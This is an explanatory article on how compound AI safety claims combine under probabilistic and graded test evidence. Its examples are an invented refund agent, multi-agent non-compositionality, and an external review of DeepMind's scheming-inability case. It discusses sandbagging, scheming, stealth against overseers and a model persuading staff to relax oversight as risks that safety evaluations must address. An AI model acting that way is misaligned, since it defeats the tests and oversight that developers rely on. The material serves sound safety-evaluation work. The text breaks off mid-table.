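# Checking compound safety claims about AI systems against graded, probabilistic and undecided test results

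## Compound safety claims and the kinds of evidence that bear on them

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system does not cause some harm, or causes it only rarely, in a given use. Developers combine such claims in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are established in nuclear energy, aviation and rail, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to the most capable AI models. It starts with the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for a test result to support it.

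Many safety claims combine several smaller claims, because a system that avoids one kind of harm while causing another is not safe. Logic has exact rules for combining claims that are each known to be true or false, but tests of AI systems seldom settle claims that way. A test may produce 3 failures in 500 runs, a severity score of 4 out of 10, or a log file that breaks off halfway. Working out what such results imply for the whole claim takes some care.

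### The classical rule

A compound claim is built from simpler claims, called its parts, using "and", "or" and "not". A conjunction joins parts with "and" and is true only if all of them are true. A disjunction joins parts with "or" and is true if at least one of them is true. The negation of a claim puts "not" in front of it and is true exactly when the claim is false. The negation of a conjunction is a disjunction. For example, denying that a system "does not leak data and does not overpay" means saying that it leaks data, overpays, or does both.

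A conjunction is true exactly when every part is true. With three parts there are eight combinations of true and false, and only one makes the conjunction true. One false part makes the whole conjunction false. Certifying it as true is harder, since every part needs a verdict of "true". If two parts are true and the third is unknown, the conjunction could be true or false, and the rule does not determine which. Assigning the third part "very likely" or "0.99" does not help, because the rule covers only the values true and false.

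This mismatch occurs throughout the practice of safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as "a true/false statement about a property of a particular object". It lists test results, field data, expert judgement and formal methods among the evidence for such claims, and much of that evidence comes in degrees.

### An invented example: the refund assistant

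Take an AI agent that an online shop uses to answer customers, look up orders and pay refunds. The agent is invented, and so are all the figures about it. It must not disclose other customers' data, pay unauthorised refunds or misreport its actions. One trial is one session, meaning one complete conversation with a customer, which the testers draw at random from the shop's ordinary traffic. The shop's safety claim is a conjunction of three parts:

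- The assistant discloses another customer's data in at most 1% of sessions.
- It pays an unauthorised refund in at most 1% of sessions.
- It misreports its own actions in at most 1% of sessions.

(A real shop would hardly put up with one leak in every hundred conversations. The figure keeps the arithmetic easy.)

Each part of a compound safety claim sets a limit on a failure rate, which is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated distribution, ends in a stated failure. The rate depends on the distribution as well as the failure. For example, the same assistant will probably give unauthorised refunds much more often to people who are trying to trick it than to ordinary shoppers.

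The parts are about probabilities, but each is either true or false. The disclosure rate either is at most 1% or it isn't, even if nobody has measured it. If the three rates were 0.4%, 0.9% and 1.2%, the third part would be false, and so would the shop's claim. The classical rule therefore still applies to the parts. However, the shop doesn't know the true rates and has only evidence about them.

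### What a number such as 0.99 can mean

Suppose the testers' report contains the line "no disclosure: 0.99". The number could mean at least three things, and the rule for combining it with other results depends on which is meant.

A probability attached to a safety claim could be a rate, such as 99 sessions in 100 being free of disclosure. A rate is a fact about the assistant and its customers, regardless of what anyone believes. The probability could also be a credence, which is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) likewise distinguishes physical probability, such as the chance that a radium atom decays within 10,000 years, from a person's degree of confidence. It adds a third concept, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a statement, and warns that the boundaries between the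 three are not sharp, since a reasonable person's confidence should depend on both the evidence and the physical chances.

The difference between a credence and a rate matters a lot to the shop. A reviewer with a credence of 0.99 that the assistant never discloses data thinks the fault very probably does not exist. A tester who knows that 99% of sessions are free of disclosures knows that the fault exists, and expects about 100 sessions with leaks in every 10,000. A credence can also be about a rate, since a reviewer may have a credence of 0.7 that the disclosure rate is at most 1%.

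The third possibility is a grade, a score for how fully an output or run has a property. A judge (a person, program or language model that labels or scores the tested system's outputs) might give 0.99 to the assistant's summary of a refund because the amount and the reason are right but the time is a minute off. This score means that the summary is almost entirely accurate, with no randomness or doubt involved.

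Fuzzy logic is the branch of logic that deals with such grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains that statements such as "Petr is young" get a degree of truth from 0 to 1, and that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts. In the original form of fuzzy logic, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, "or" takes the larger, and "not" turns x into 1 − x. A reply that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for politeness therefore scores 0.6 for being both. When every degree is 0 or 1, these operations give the same answers as the classical rules.

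The probability of a conjunction cannot be computed from the probabilities of its parts alone, which matters for anyone combining test results. A fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and tails with probability 0.5, but the probability that one toss lands both heads and tails is 0. The conjunction of "heads" with "heads" also has two parts with probability 0.5, but its probability is 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) reports that Hans Reichenbach and Hugues Leblanc treated probabilities as a generalised kind of truth value, while Alfred Tarski and Ernest Adams rejected that reading because the probabilities of the parts do not determine the probability of the whole.

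Some tests end in an undecided verdict, which is neither pass nor fail, because the evidence is missing, invalid or contradictory. For example, the log may stop before the refund goes through, or two judges may interpret the same reply in opposite ways. Recording such a session as 0.5 would misreport it, because a rate, grade or credence of 0.5 is a definite finding and the testers have not made one.

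Testers can estimate a failure rate by running sessions and counting failures, which gives a figure with sampling error. Engineers can instead compute the rate from a model that describes the assistant as a set of states, with a probability for each step from one state to the next. Suppose that in their model the assistant skips the identity check in 2% of sessions, then pays an unauthorised refund in a quarter of those sessions and in no others. The computed rate of unauthorised refunds is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 0.5%. This figure is exact for the model, with no sampling error, but it applies to the real assistant only to the extent that the model describes the assistant accurately.

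### The conjunction bounds

The probabilities of the parts of a conjunction limit its probability to a range but do not determine it exactly. To find the range, we write A1 to An for claims about one randomly drawn session, such as "this session contains no disclosure", and p1 to pn for their probabilities.

The probability that all the claims are true is at most the probability of the least probable claim, because all of them can be true only when that one is.

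For the lower end, look at how the conjunction can fail. It is false exactly when at least one part is false, and the part Ai is false with probability 1 − pi. Adding up these n probabilities counts every session with a failure at least once, and counts a session with two failures twice. The sum can therefore be too high but never too low, and the probability of at least one failure is at most n − (p1 + … + pn). Subtracting this from 1 gives the lower end, and since no probability is negative, 0 replaces the result if it falls below 0:

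max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(A1 and … and An) ≤ min(p1, …, pn)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the lower of these conjunction bounds in a more general form, which it credits to Patrick Suppes. In any valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. A companion theorem shows that, when the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, this is the tightest limit possible without further information.

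If the parts are independent, meaning that learning whether some of them hold never changes the probability of the others, the range shrinks to the single value p1 × … × pn.

If each of the refund assistant's three failure rates is exactly 1%, each p is 0.99. The probability that a session has no failure is then at least 2.97 − 2 = 0.97 and at most 0.99, and under independence it is the product, 0.970299. So between 1% and 3% of sessions contain some failure, or 2.97% under independence. In 10,000 sessions, 100 have a disclosure, 100 an unauthorised refund and 100 a misreport. The number of sessions with any failure ranges from 100, if the three always occur together, to 300, if no two ever do.

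Either pattern could happen. A customer who talks the assistant into a refund it should not pay may also prompt a false report about that refund, so that both failures occur in the same session. Disclosures might instead come from order enquiries, unauthorised refunds from complaints, and misreports from long, confused chats, in which case the failures would hardly overlap. The shop can find out which pattern it has from a record of every failure in each session, but not from three separate totals of 100.

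For this conjunction, assuming independence only lowers the figure from a worst case of 3% to 2.97%. For disjunctions, the same assumption can be seriously misleading. The probability of a disjunction is at least that of its most probable part, and at most the sum of its parts' probabilities (or 1, if the sum is larger). Suppose the shop adds two safeguards against unauthorised refunds, an automatic filter and a human approver, and each stops 99% of bad payments. The probability that at least one of them stops a given bad payment is between 99% and 100%. If they were independent, it would be 99.99%, and one bad payment in 10,000 would get through. But if the same well-forged receipts fool both, the second safeguard adds nothing and one bad payment in 100 gets through.

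When a compound claim mixes "and" with "or", adding up the uncertainties of all the listed premises gives a needlessly high limit on the claim's uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the claim "p and (q or r)", where p has probability 10/11 and q and r have 9/11 each. If an irrelevant fourth premise with probability 7/11 is also listed, the sum shows only that the claim's uncertainty is at most 9/11. Dropping that premise lowers the limit to 5/11. Because the claim needs only one of q and r to be true, each of their uncertainties can be given half weight, which lowers the limit to 3/11. A safety case that lists every piece of support and adds up all the doubts therefore makes its conclusion look less certain than it is.

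The bounds also widen as the number of parts grows. With 100 parts at 0.99 each, the bounds are 0 and 0.99, which rule out almost nothing. If the parts were independent, the probability that all of them hold would be about 0.37. But it can be as low as 0, as in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, where each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing and the probability that all of them lose is 0. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is based on this kind of case.

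The bounds follow from the axioms of probability alone, so they hold for rates and for any credences that obey those axioms, including a reviewer's confidence in a safety case. For grades, however, fuzzy logic offers several versions of "and". The three best-known versions for two parts are the smaller value, the product, and max(0, x + y − 1), which are the same formulas as the upper bound, the independent case and the lower bound, respectively. In fuzzy logic the analyst chooses one as a definition, whereas with rates the answer depends on how much the failures overlap. A testing program that scores "and" by taking the minimum follows an accepted rule for grades. Given rates, it returns the most favourable figure consistent with the data, which for the refund assistant is 0.99 when the true rate may be 0.97.

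### "And" inside and outside a probability

The shop's claim is easy to confuse with a stronger one. Let D, R and M stand for a disclosure, an unauthorised refund and a misreport in one session. The shop claims that

P(D) ≤ 1% and P(R) ≤ 1% and P(M) ≤ 1%.

A manager might summarise this as "at least 99% of sessions are free of every failure", which is

P(no D and no R and no M) ≥ 99%.

The shop's version uses "and" to join three separate claims about rates. Each claim is either true or false, so the classical rule for "and" applies. The manager's version is a single claim about the probability that three events all occur in one session, so the conjunction bounds apply.

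The manager's claim implies the shop's. If at most 1% of sessions contain any failure, then at most 1% contain a disclosure, and the same goes for the other two kinds of failure. The reverse does not hold. In the case of 300 bad sessions in 10,000, every part of the shop's claim is true, but only 97% of sessions are clean. The shop's claim only caps each rate at 1%, and the true rates may be lower, even zero, so the share of clean sessions could be anywhere from 97% to 100%.

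Logicians found the same problem with the word "probably", for which C. L. Hamblin introduced a symbol in 1959. One way to make the word precise is to call a statement probable if its probability reaches some threshold above one half. On that reading, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "probably A" and "probably B" do not imply "probably A and B", because the probabilities of A and B can each be just above the threshold while the probability of their conjunction is below it. Goemans and colleagues allow for a similar problem across whole fields of risk. Their template includes a side-claim (a claim that the parts together imply the whole), part of which is that risks acceptable one by one do not add up to an unacceptable total.

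A shop that wants the manager's version can test for it directly by counting the sessions with any failure. Or it can keep three separate limits, not necessarily equal, that add up to 1%. For example, if the system meets limits of 0.2% for disclosures, 0.3% for unauthorised refunds and 0.5% for misreports, at least 99% of sessions are clean, however the failures overlap. The limit for disclosures is the strictest because the shop cannot take back a leak.

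## Splitting a claim into parts, and when the parts do not imply the whole

Someone at the shop chose the three limits on the refund assistant. When the parts of a claim are poorly chosen, they can all be true while the whole claim is false. Testing the parts more thoroughly does not help, because this can happen even when nobody doubts any of them.

### Decomposition, substitution and side-claims

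Many safety cases, including the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues, use a notation called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE). In CAE, arguments are the steps from narrower claims to broader ones. The template relies mainly on two kinds of argument, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition breaks a claim into claims about its parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar, testable thing. For example, "the system is bad at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the system fails a set of vulnerability-finding tasks".

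Both steps depend on a side-claim. For a decomposition, it is that the parts cover everything that matters to the whole. For a substitution, it is that the test resembles the real situation. With the side-claim written out as a premise, a decomposition looks like this:

part 1 and … and part n are true; if all the parts are true, the whole is true; therefore the whole is true.

This form is valid whatever the parts are about, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a part or the side-claim. The side-claim needs evidence as much as the parts do. A reviewer who is certain of every part but has a credence of 0.8 in the side-claim will have a credence of 0.8 in the whole.

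Suppose the shop's real aim is that the assistant does its customers no harm, and the assistant can also change delivery addresses. Sending a parcel to the wrong house breaks none of the three limits, so all three parts can be true while customers lose their goods. Substitution can also go wrong. If the testers hire students to play the customers, the results apply to real traffic only if the students behave like real customers, and honest students may not think of forging a receipt.

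Some side-claims are true by definition and need no evidence. Goemans and colleagues split cyberattacks into conventional ones and novel ones, which do not resemble any known kind, so every attack is one or the other. They also list two reasons why a test might understate what a model can do: the testers did not try hard enough to bring out its abilities, or the model deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. The side-claim that these are all the important reasons depends on facts, and the template leaves it as an assumption without evidence.

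The middle of the template covers the risk that the AI helps a person without technical expertise to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. It splits the test for this risk into two parts, so the system must score below one threshold on a set of tasks about finding vulnerabilities and below another on a set about exploiting them. According to the accompanying text, the tasks are adequate if failure "in either task suite" implies that the risk is of no concern. Much can depend on the word "either", because the template requires failure in both suites.

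"Either" is ambiguous here. It could mean that failing one set of tasks is enough to meet the requirement (a disjunction) or that the system must fail both (a conjunction). The right reading depends on how attacks work. An attacker who has to find a vulnerability and then exploit it, and can do neither without help, is stopped if the AI can't help with one of the two. But an attacker who buys a known vulnerability needs help only with exploiting it, so the AI's failure at finding vulnerabilities doesn't prevent the attack. Since the template lists both results as parts, the conjunction is probably the intended reading, and it is also the more cautious one.

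### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Splitting a claim by component makes it especially easy to overlook something. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two AI agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone.

The proof models what agents can do as a finite set of capabilities, such as reading a database or sending an email, and a list of rules. Each rule has one or more prerequisites and one or more results, and the results become available once all the prerequisites are present. Spera calls this structure a directed hypergraph. It differs from an ordinary directed graph in that an arrow can start from several points instead of just one.

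The closure of a set of capabilities X, written cl(X), is everything an agent starting with X can end up with. To compute it, we start with X, apply every rule whose prerequisites are all present, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. X is safe if cl(X) contains no forbidden capabilities.

Suppose the shop replaces its refund assistant with two agents. The records agent can read every customer's record (capability r) but cannot write to anyone outside the shop. The mail agent can write to any customer (capability m) but cannot open the records. The forbidden capability, f, is sending one customer's data to another. The only rule is that r and m together give f.

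1. The records agent starts with {r}. The rule also requires m, so it does not apply, and cl({r}) = {r}. The records agent is safe.
2. The mail agent starts with {m}. The rule also requires r, so again it does not apply, and cl({m}) = {m}. The mail agent is safe.
3. Together the agents have {r, m}. Both prerequisites are present, the rule applies, and cl({r, m}) = {r, m, f}. The pair is unsafe.

The shop example is Spera's counterexample with the capabilities relabeled. No smaller counterexample exists, because with only two capabilities, one of them forbidden, two safe agents have at most one harmless capability between them, so pooling their capabilities adds nothing.

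Here the records agent and the mail agent are each certainly safe, but the two together are not. The false premise is therefore the side-claim that safe agents make a safe pair.

The theorem implies only that a combination of safe agents can be unsafe, not that every such combination is. It assumes that some rule leading to a forbidden capability has at least two prerequisites, and that the agents pool their capabilities completely. If the shop's two agents cannot pass anything to each other, directly or through shared files, the records agent cannot hand over a record, and the set {r, m} does not describe anything the shop is running.

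Systems in which every rule has a single prerequisite escape the theorem. Take any capability that two agents can reach together in such a system. Either one of them had it from the start, or a rule produced it from one earlier capability, which in turn was there from the start or came from one earlier capability, and so on. The chain leads back to a single starting capability, and the agent that had it could have followed the whole chain alone. In symbols, cl(X ∪ Y) = cl(X) ∪ cl(Y), so two safe agents always make a safe pair. (Spera states this for agents whose closures do not overlap, but the argument works without that condition.)

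The escape depends on how the real system works, which a diagram can misrepresent. If an engineer draws the shop's two agents as an ordinary graph with one arrow per prerequisite, the graph cannot represent the joint rule unless the engineer adds an artificial point for "r and m". Without that point, the diagram shows no danger, although the agents can still leak data.

Spera examined 900 sequences of tool calls from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%) contained at least one dependency with several prerequisites. For one benchmark, an automated procedure identified the dependencies, and two human annotators checked only a tenth of the sample. Joint prerequisites therefore seem ordinary in work with many tools, but the study's figure does not measure how often they lead to something forbidden.

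As Spera acknowledges, the phenomenon is old. Security researchers have studied for decades how someone can combine harmless-looking permissions into a dangerous one. The model adds a way to state the missing part of the claim. A minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that makes a forbidden capability reachable, but no longer does so if any member is removed. Apart from {f}, the shop's only minimal unsafe set is {r, m}. A group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set.

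Computing the closure of a group's pooled capabilities is enough to check that group, and takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. A precomputed list of minimal unsafe sets is useful when agents join and leave often, but it can get very long. If a forbidden goal requires one tool from each of 20 pairs of interchangeable tools, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets.

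Two of the paper's further theorems are wrong as stated. One is that checking whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is computationally hard (coNP-complete). The check takes only one closure computation for the whole set and one more with each member removed in turn. The other theorem is that added capabilities bring diminishing returns. This fails on the paper's own counterexample, where r and m each add one capability alone but add three together. Neither mistake affects the central theorem, which anyone can check by hand.

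These results depend on the rule list being complete. If the list omits the rule that joins r and m, the closure of {r, m} appears safe. The computation replaces the broad side-claim that safe agents make a safe pair with a narrower one, that the list contains every rule that matters. This narrower claim still needs evidence from outside the model.

### Why restrictions can combine safely while usefulness does not

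Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, conclude that security composes and utility does not, which at first looks like the opposite of Spera's result. They study a language model that serves many users from one set of weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) but gives each user a profile that switches off some of the model's internal capacity. The profile sets a level for each of many network components, and a lower level removes more capacity.

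Two profiles can be combined by taking either the lower or the higher level in every component. A user under two restrictions gets the lower levels. Two users who pool their answers can do whatever either of them can do, so the paper represents them by a profile with the higher levels. Vanagas and colleagues' claim that security composes is about stacked restrictions on one user. Spera's theorem is about pooling, on which the two papers agree. Vanagas and colleagues point out that colluding users can send each question to whichever of them can get it answered, and that separate guarantees for each user do not add up to a guarantee for the group. Stacked restrictions are also harmless in Spera's model, because every subset of a safe set is safe.

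Security in their work means that the model's accuracy on hazardous questions is at most the accuracy of guessing plus a small tolerance. With four answer options and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the limit is 30%. The proof that security survives further restrictions assumes that removing capacity never raises accuracy on those questions. A profile that combines the restrictions of two others has no more capacity than either of them, so its accuracy is no higher than the lower of theirs. If either one meets the limit, the combination does too.

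The assumption does not always hold. Vanagas and colleagues restricted single components of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and took 2,016 measurements on hazardous questions and on ordinary school and university subjects. Accuracy rose in 383 of them, by as much as 4.3 points. The assumption held better for combined profiles. On questions held out from the search for good profiles, no combination lost more than 2.4 points of the suppression that one of its profiles achieved alone, and none of these losses was statistically significant. If 2.4 points were the true worst case, the 30% limit would become 32.4% for combinations, but it is only the largest loss measured.

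"Security" also overstates what these profiles achieved. On the held-out questions, the full model beat guessing by 40.1 points in biology, and the biology profile removed 3.8 of those points. With the cybersecurity profile, accuracy on cybersecurity questions was 1 point higher than before. The experiment shows that partial suppression mostly survives further restrictions, but it does not show that the profiles bring the model close to guessing on dangerous topics.

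Utility is different because an answer is either right or wrong, while the right answer's lead over the model's other candidate answers comes in degrees. Suppose that lead is 1.0, and each of two restrictions lowers it by 0.6. Under either restriction alone, the lead is 0.4 and the answer is still right, but under both it is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. If every question is like this, neither restriction alone reduces the number of right answers, but together they reduce it to zero. So no formula based only on the two separate losses can give a useful limit on the combined loss.

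The same thing happened in SmolLM2-1.7B, another small model. None of three profiles by itself changed the model's accuracy on a set of philosophy, history, law and economics questions by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. A developer whose compound claim includes "and the system still does its job" therefore has to test that part with all the restrictions on at the same time.

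### Google DeepMind's case: lacking either ability is enough

The parts of a safety claim can be joined by "or" instead of "and". Google DeepMind did this in a 2025 safety case about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The case covers the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, inside the company. Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little input from DeepMind. They could not establish whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research.

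DeepMind's case assumes that a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to act without human overseers noticing, and the case counts a model as having it only if it matches the most skilled humans. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge. DeepMind's tests are meant to show that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

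Let H stand for "the model can cause severe harm", S for "it has the stealth" and A for "it has the awareness".

1. The premise is: if H, then S and A.
2. Turning the conditional around gives: if not (S and A), then not H.
3. De Morgan's law, the rule for negating a conjunction, makes "not (S and A)" the same as "not S or not A".
4. Therefore: if not S or not A, then not H.

The reasoning is valid. If the premise is true, a developer who has shown that the model lacks stealth can stop there.

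The calculation is the same as for the shop's two safeguards against unauthorised refunds. If the credence is 0.9 for each inability, the credence that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities can be anything from 0.9 to 1, and is 0.99 if the inabilities are independent.

A single fault could undermine both sets of tests, just as forged receipts could fool both safeguards. Barrett and colleagues describe several such faults. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging in either set. The testers may not have brought out everything the model could do. They also mostly tested the model on its own, but a deployed model may have tools, a memory and information from earlier sessions.

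Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has both abilities and hides them during testing, and that the remaining doubts about the two are independent. The credence in each inability is still 0.9, but the credence that the model lacks at least one ability is now about 0.947. If all of the doubt is shared, it falls to 0.9. Sandbagging is a particular problem for this argument because the argument fails only if the model has both abilities, and a stealthy model that knows it is being tested is the one best able to fail both sets of tests on purpose.

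The tests also provide less evidence than one would expect from their number. The reviewers counted nine of the eleven awareness tasks as variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it must change a configuration file to finish its job. They found that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support.

### Counterexamples to the premise

Better tests of a model's abilities do not help if the premise that severe harm requires both abilities is false. Suppose we have a credence of 0.8 in that premise and 0.9 that the model lacks at least one of the abilities. The conjunction bounds then guarantee only that our credence in the conclusion, that the model cannot cause severe harm, should be at least 0.7. If better tests raise the 0.9 to 0.99, this minimum rises to 0.79.

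DeepMind supports the premise with an analogy to human employees. It assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, except perhaps the most skilled, and infers that an AI under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" for this, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph in it giving the analogy.

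The paper cites two accidents in response. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and, by an estimate the paper quotes, cost at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything. Both companies accepted a bad change through their normal channels, and their ordinary controls did not stop it.

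CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold for financial damage at $1 billion from a single incident, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that.

Both cases were also accidents, whereas DeepMind is worried about a model that intends harm, but they are still relevant. If a careless employee can cause billions in damage with one ordinary-looking update, a malicious one presumably can too. Making a harmful update look ordinary takes some stealth, but hardly as much as the most skilled humans have. The accidents therefore count against the level of stealth in the premise more than against the idea that deliberate harm needs some stealth.

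### Is the objection to "or" a logical one?

Barrett and colleagues also object to the argument's disjunctive form, which the CAE guidance they follow discourages because adequate confidence often requires both subclaims. They recommend that DeepMind change the "or" to an "and" and show that the model lacks both stealth and awareness.

The "or" is logically sound, because the four steps above are valid and a rule of notation cannot make them invalid. The reviewers also use disjunctions themselves. They give six objections to DeepMind's use of test results and state that any one of them, if strong enough, defeats the claim. This is correct because a conjunction is false if any of its parts is false.

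The guidance addresses a sensible concern about confidence. A developer who needs only one of two inabilities may be tempted to test one well and the other badly, which leaves the argument without a real backup. That is a reason to ask for good evidence on both, but the claim is still a disjunction when both are well supported.

The reviewers' more serious reasons are about the facts. "Severe harm requires stealth and awareness" combines two premises, that severe harm requires stealth and that it requires awareness. A developer who shows that the model lacks one of these abilities relies only on the premise about that ability. The reviewers dispute both premises. They argue that a model without awareness could still do severe harm if someone supplies the relevant information in its instructions, and that a model without stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight, or act in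 the open if the people around it approve.

If they are right, the safety claim cannot use "or", because the premise behind it, that severe harm requires both abilities, is false. Their conjunction needs only the weaker premise that severe harm requires at least one of the two abilities. By the same law of De Morgan, a model that lacks both is then safe. The weaker premise is easier to believe, but the tests must now show that both abilities are absent. If the credence in each inability is 0.9, the credence in both together is between 0.8 and 0.9. Under independence it is 0.81, compared with 0.99 for the disjunction.

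Even that may not be enough to support DeepMind's headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". An unreliable model could push out a disastrous update by mistake, without stealth or awareness of its situation, and the reviewers list unreliability as a possible source of severe harm. They recommend that DeepMind either narrow the headline claim or add arguments for the other routes to harm. Narrowing it to harm through scheming would make the original "or" much easier to defend, because scheming is covert by definition and so requires some stealth, although how much would remain open. The shop would face the same choice over its delivery addresses. It could add a fourth limit for wrongly changed addresses or claim only that the assistant keeps to its three existing limits.

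## Failure counts from repeated tests

Once the shop has set its three limits, it needs evidence that the refund assistant keeps to them. The most direct evidence is a failure count. The testers run n sessions, a judge marks each one as a failure or not, and the testers add up the failures. Suppose for now that the judge makes no mistakes and leaves no session undecided.

### An upper bound for one failure rate

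A clean record does not prove a low failure rate. An assistant that discloses data in 1% of sessions has a 37% chance of completing 100 sessions without a disclosure, and a chance of just under 5% (0.99^299) of completing 299. So if testers run 299 sessions and claim a rate of at most 1% only when none has a disclosure, they have at most a 5% chance of making that claim about an assistant whose true rate is higher.

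The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which two statisticians published in 1934, extends this reasoning to any number of failures. Given k failures in n independent trials, the 95% bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%. With no failures, that probability is (1 − p)^n, and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is 0.997% for 299 trials and just over 1% for 298, so supporting a limit of 1% takes at least 299 trials without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

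When there are failures, a computer has to solve for p. Three failures in 500 sessions give an observed rate of 0.6%, but the upper bound is 1.54%, so this result does not support the shop's limit. One failure in 500 sessions gives an upper bound of 0.95%, which does support the limit.

If the trials are independent and share the same failure probability, the bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is, because this happens only when the failure count is unusually low. The 95% therefore describes how often the method works. A tester's credence that this particular rate is below this particular bound may differ from 0.95, because it also depends on what the tester believed before the test.

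### Testing every part at 5%

Suppose the shop tests each of its three limits in this way. Each test has at most a 5% chance of passing an assistant that breaks the limit it tests. The risk of wrongly passing the claim as a whole is also at most 5%, not the 15% found by adding the three risks together.

The rule behind this is the intersection-union test, whose classic source comes from industrial quality control. In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger (1982) considered products that must meet several standards at once. He proposed testing each parameter separately and accepting the product only if it passes every test, and showed that this keeps the risk of accepting a bad product at exactly the level chosen in advance.

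The proof that the risk stays at or below 5% is short:

1. Suppose the shop's claim is false. Then the assistant breaks at least one limit, say the one on refunds.
2. The shop makes its claim only if all three tests pass, and that includes the refund test.
3. The refund test passes with a probability of at most 5%, because the assistant breaks the refund limit.
4. All three tests passing cannot be more probable than the refund test passing, so its probability is at most 5% too.

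The proof holds however the three tests depend on one another, and it works equally well for 300 parts. In the lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing*, the hypothesis to refute is a union (at least one rate is too high) and the results that refute it form an intersection (every test passes), which explains the name.

The rule can be stated in terms of p-values. A test's p-value is the smallest error risk at which it would pass. For a limit of 1%, this is the probability of seeing no more failures than were observed if the true failure rate were exactly 1%. The conjunction passes at a given error risk only if every part passes at that risk, so its p-value is the largest of the parts' p-values.

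Suppose that in 500 sessions the testers find no disclosures, no unauthorised refunds and one misreport. The p-values are 0.007, 0.007 and 0.040, so the p-value of the conjunction is the largest, 0.040, and the claim passes at 5%. A second misreport would raise it to 0.123, and the claim would fail. Multiplying the three p-values would give a much smaller number, but a small product is evidence only that at least one part is true, and the shop has to show that all three are.

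Drug regulation relies on the same logic. Makers of most generic drugs must show that their version is equivalent to the brand-name one, meaning that the body's uptake of it is neither much lower nor much higher. In *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, Berger and Hsu treat this as an intersection-union problem and derive a more powerful test than the one specified in the official guidelines of the time.

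### Claims that do need a correction

The proof covers a single all-or-nothing claim about limits that the shop fixed before the test. Suppose the shop instead publishes an upper bound for each failure rate, whatever the results, and wants 95% confidence that all three bounds are right. Any of the three could be wrong, so the conjunction bounds apply. If each bound is right with probability 0.95, the probability that all three are right is only guaranteed to be at least 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85, which is less than the shop wants.

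The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of statements. Each of the three bounds then has to hold at the 98.33% level, so the shop needs 408 clean trials for each limit instead of 299. It also needs the correction if it plans to advertise whichever limits pass, even if others fail, because an assistant that breaks all three limits has three chances of passing a test by luck, and each lucky pass would put a false statement in the advertisement.

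A disjunction needs a correction for the same reason. Google DeepMind, for example, argued that a model is safe if it lacks either stealth or situational awareness. Suppose a developer making this argument tests for each inability at the 5% level and claims success if either test passes. If the model has both abilities, either test could wrongly pass it, so the risk of a false safety claim is up to 10%. Testing each at 2.5% brings that risk down to at most 5%. Each test therefore has to meet a stricter standard, even though "or" is logically easier to satisfy than "and".

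Statisticians call this second kind of procedure a union-intersection test. Berger and Senn (2014) note in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* that a union-intersection test made of 5% tests has an overall risk above 5%, so its individual tests must be stricter.

### How often a safe system fails

The intersection-union test controls the risk of passing an unsafe system, but it can often fail a safe one. Suppose each of the assistant's three failure rates is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. The probability of 299 clean trials for one part is 0.999^299, or 0.74. With independent trials for each part, all three pass with probability 0.74³, or 0.41, so the shop has a 59% chance of being unable to make the claim even though it is true. With ten such parts, the probability that all pass would be 0.05.

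More trials help because the testers can then tolerate a failure or two. The table gives the number of trials each part needs to keep the error risk at 5% when the failure rate limit is 1%, and the probability of passing when every true failure rate is 0.1%.

| Failures allowed per part | Trials per part | One part passes | Three independent parts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
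| 1 | 473 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
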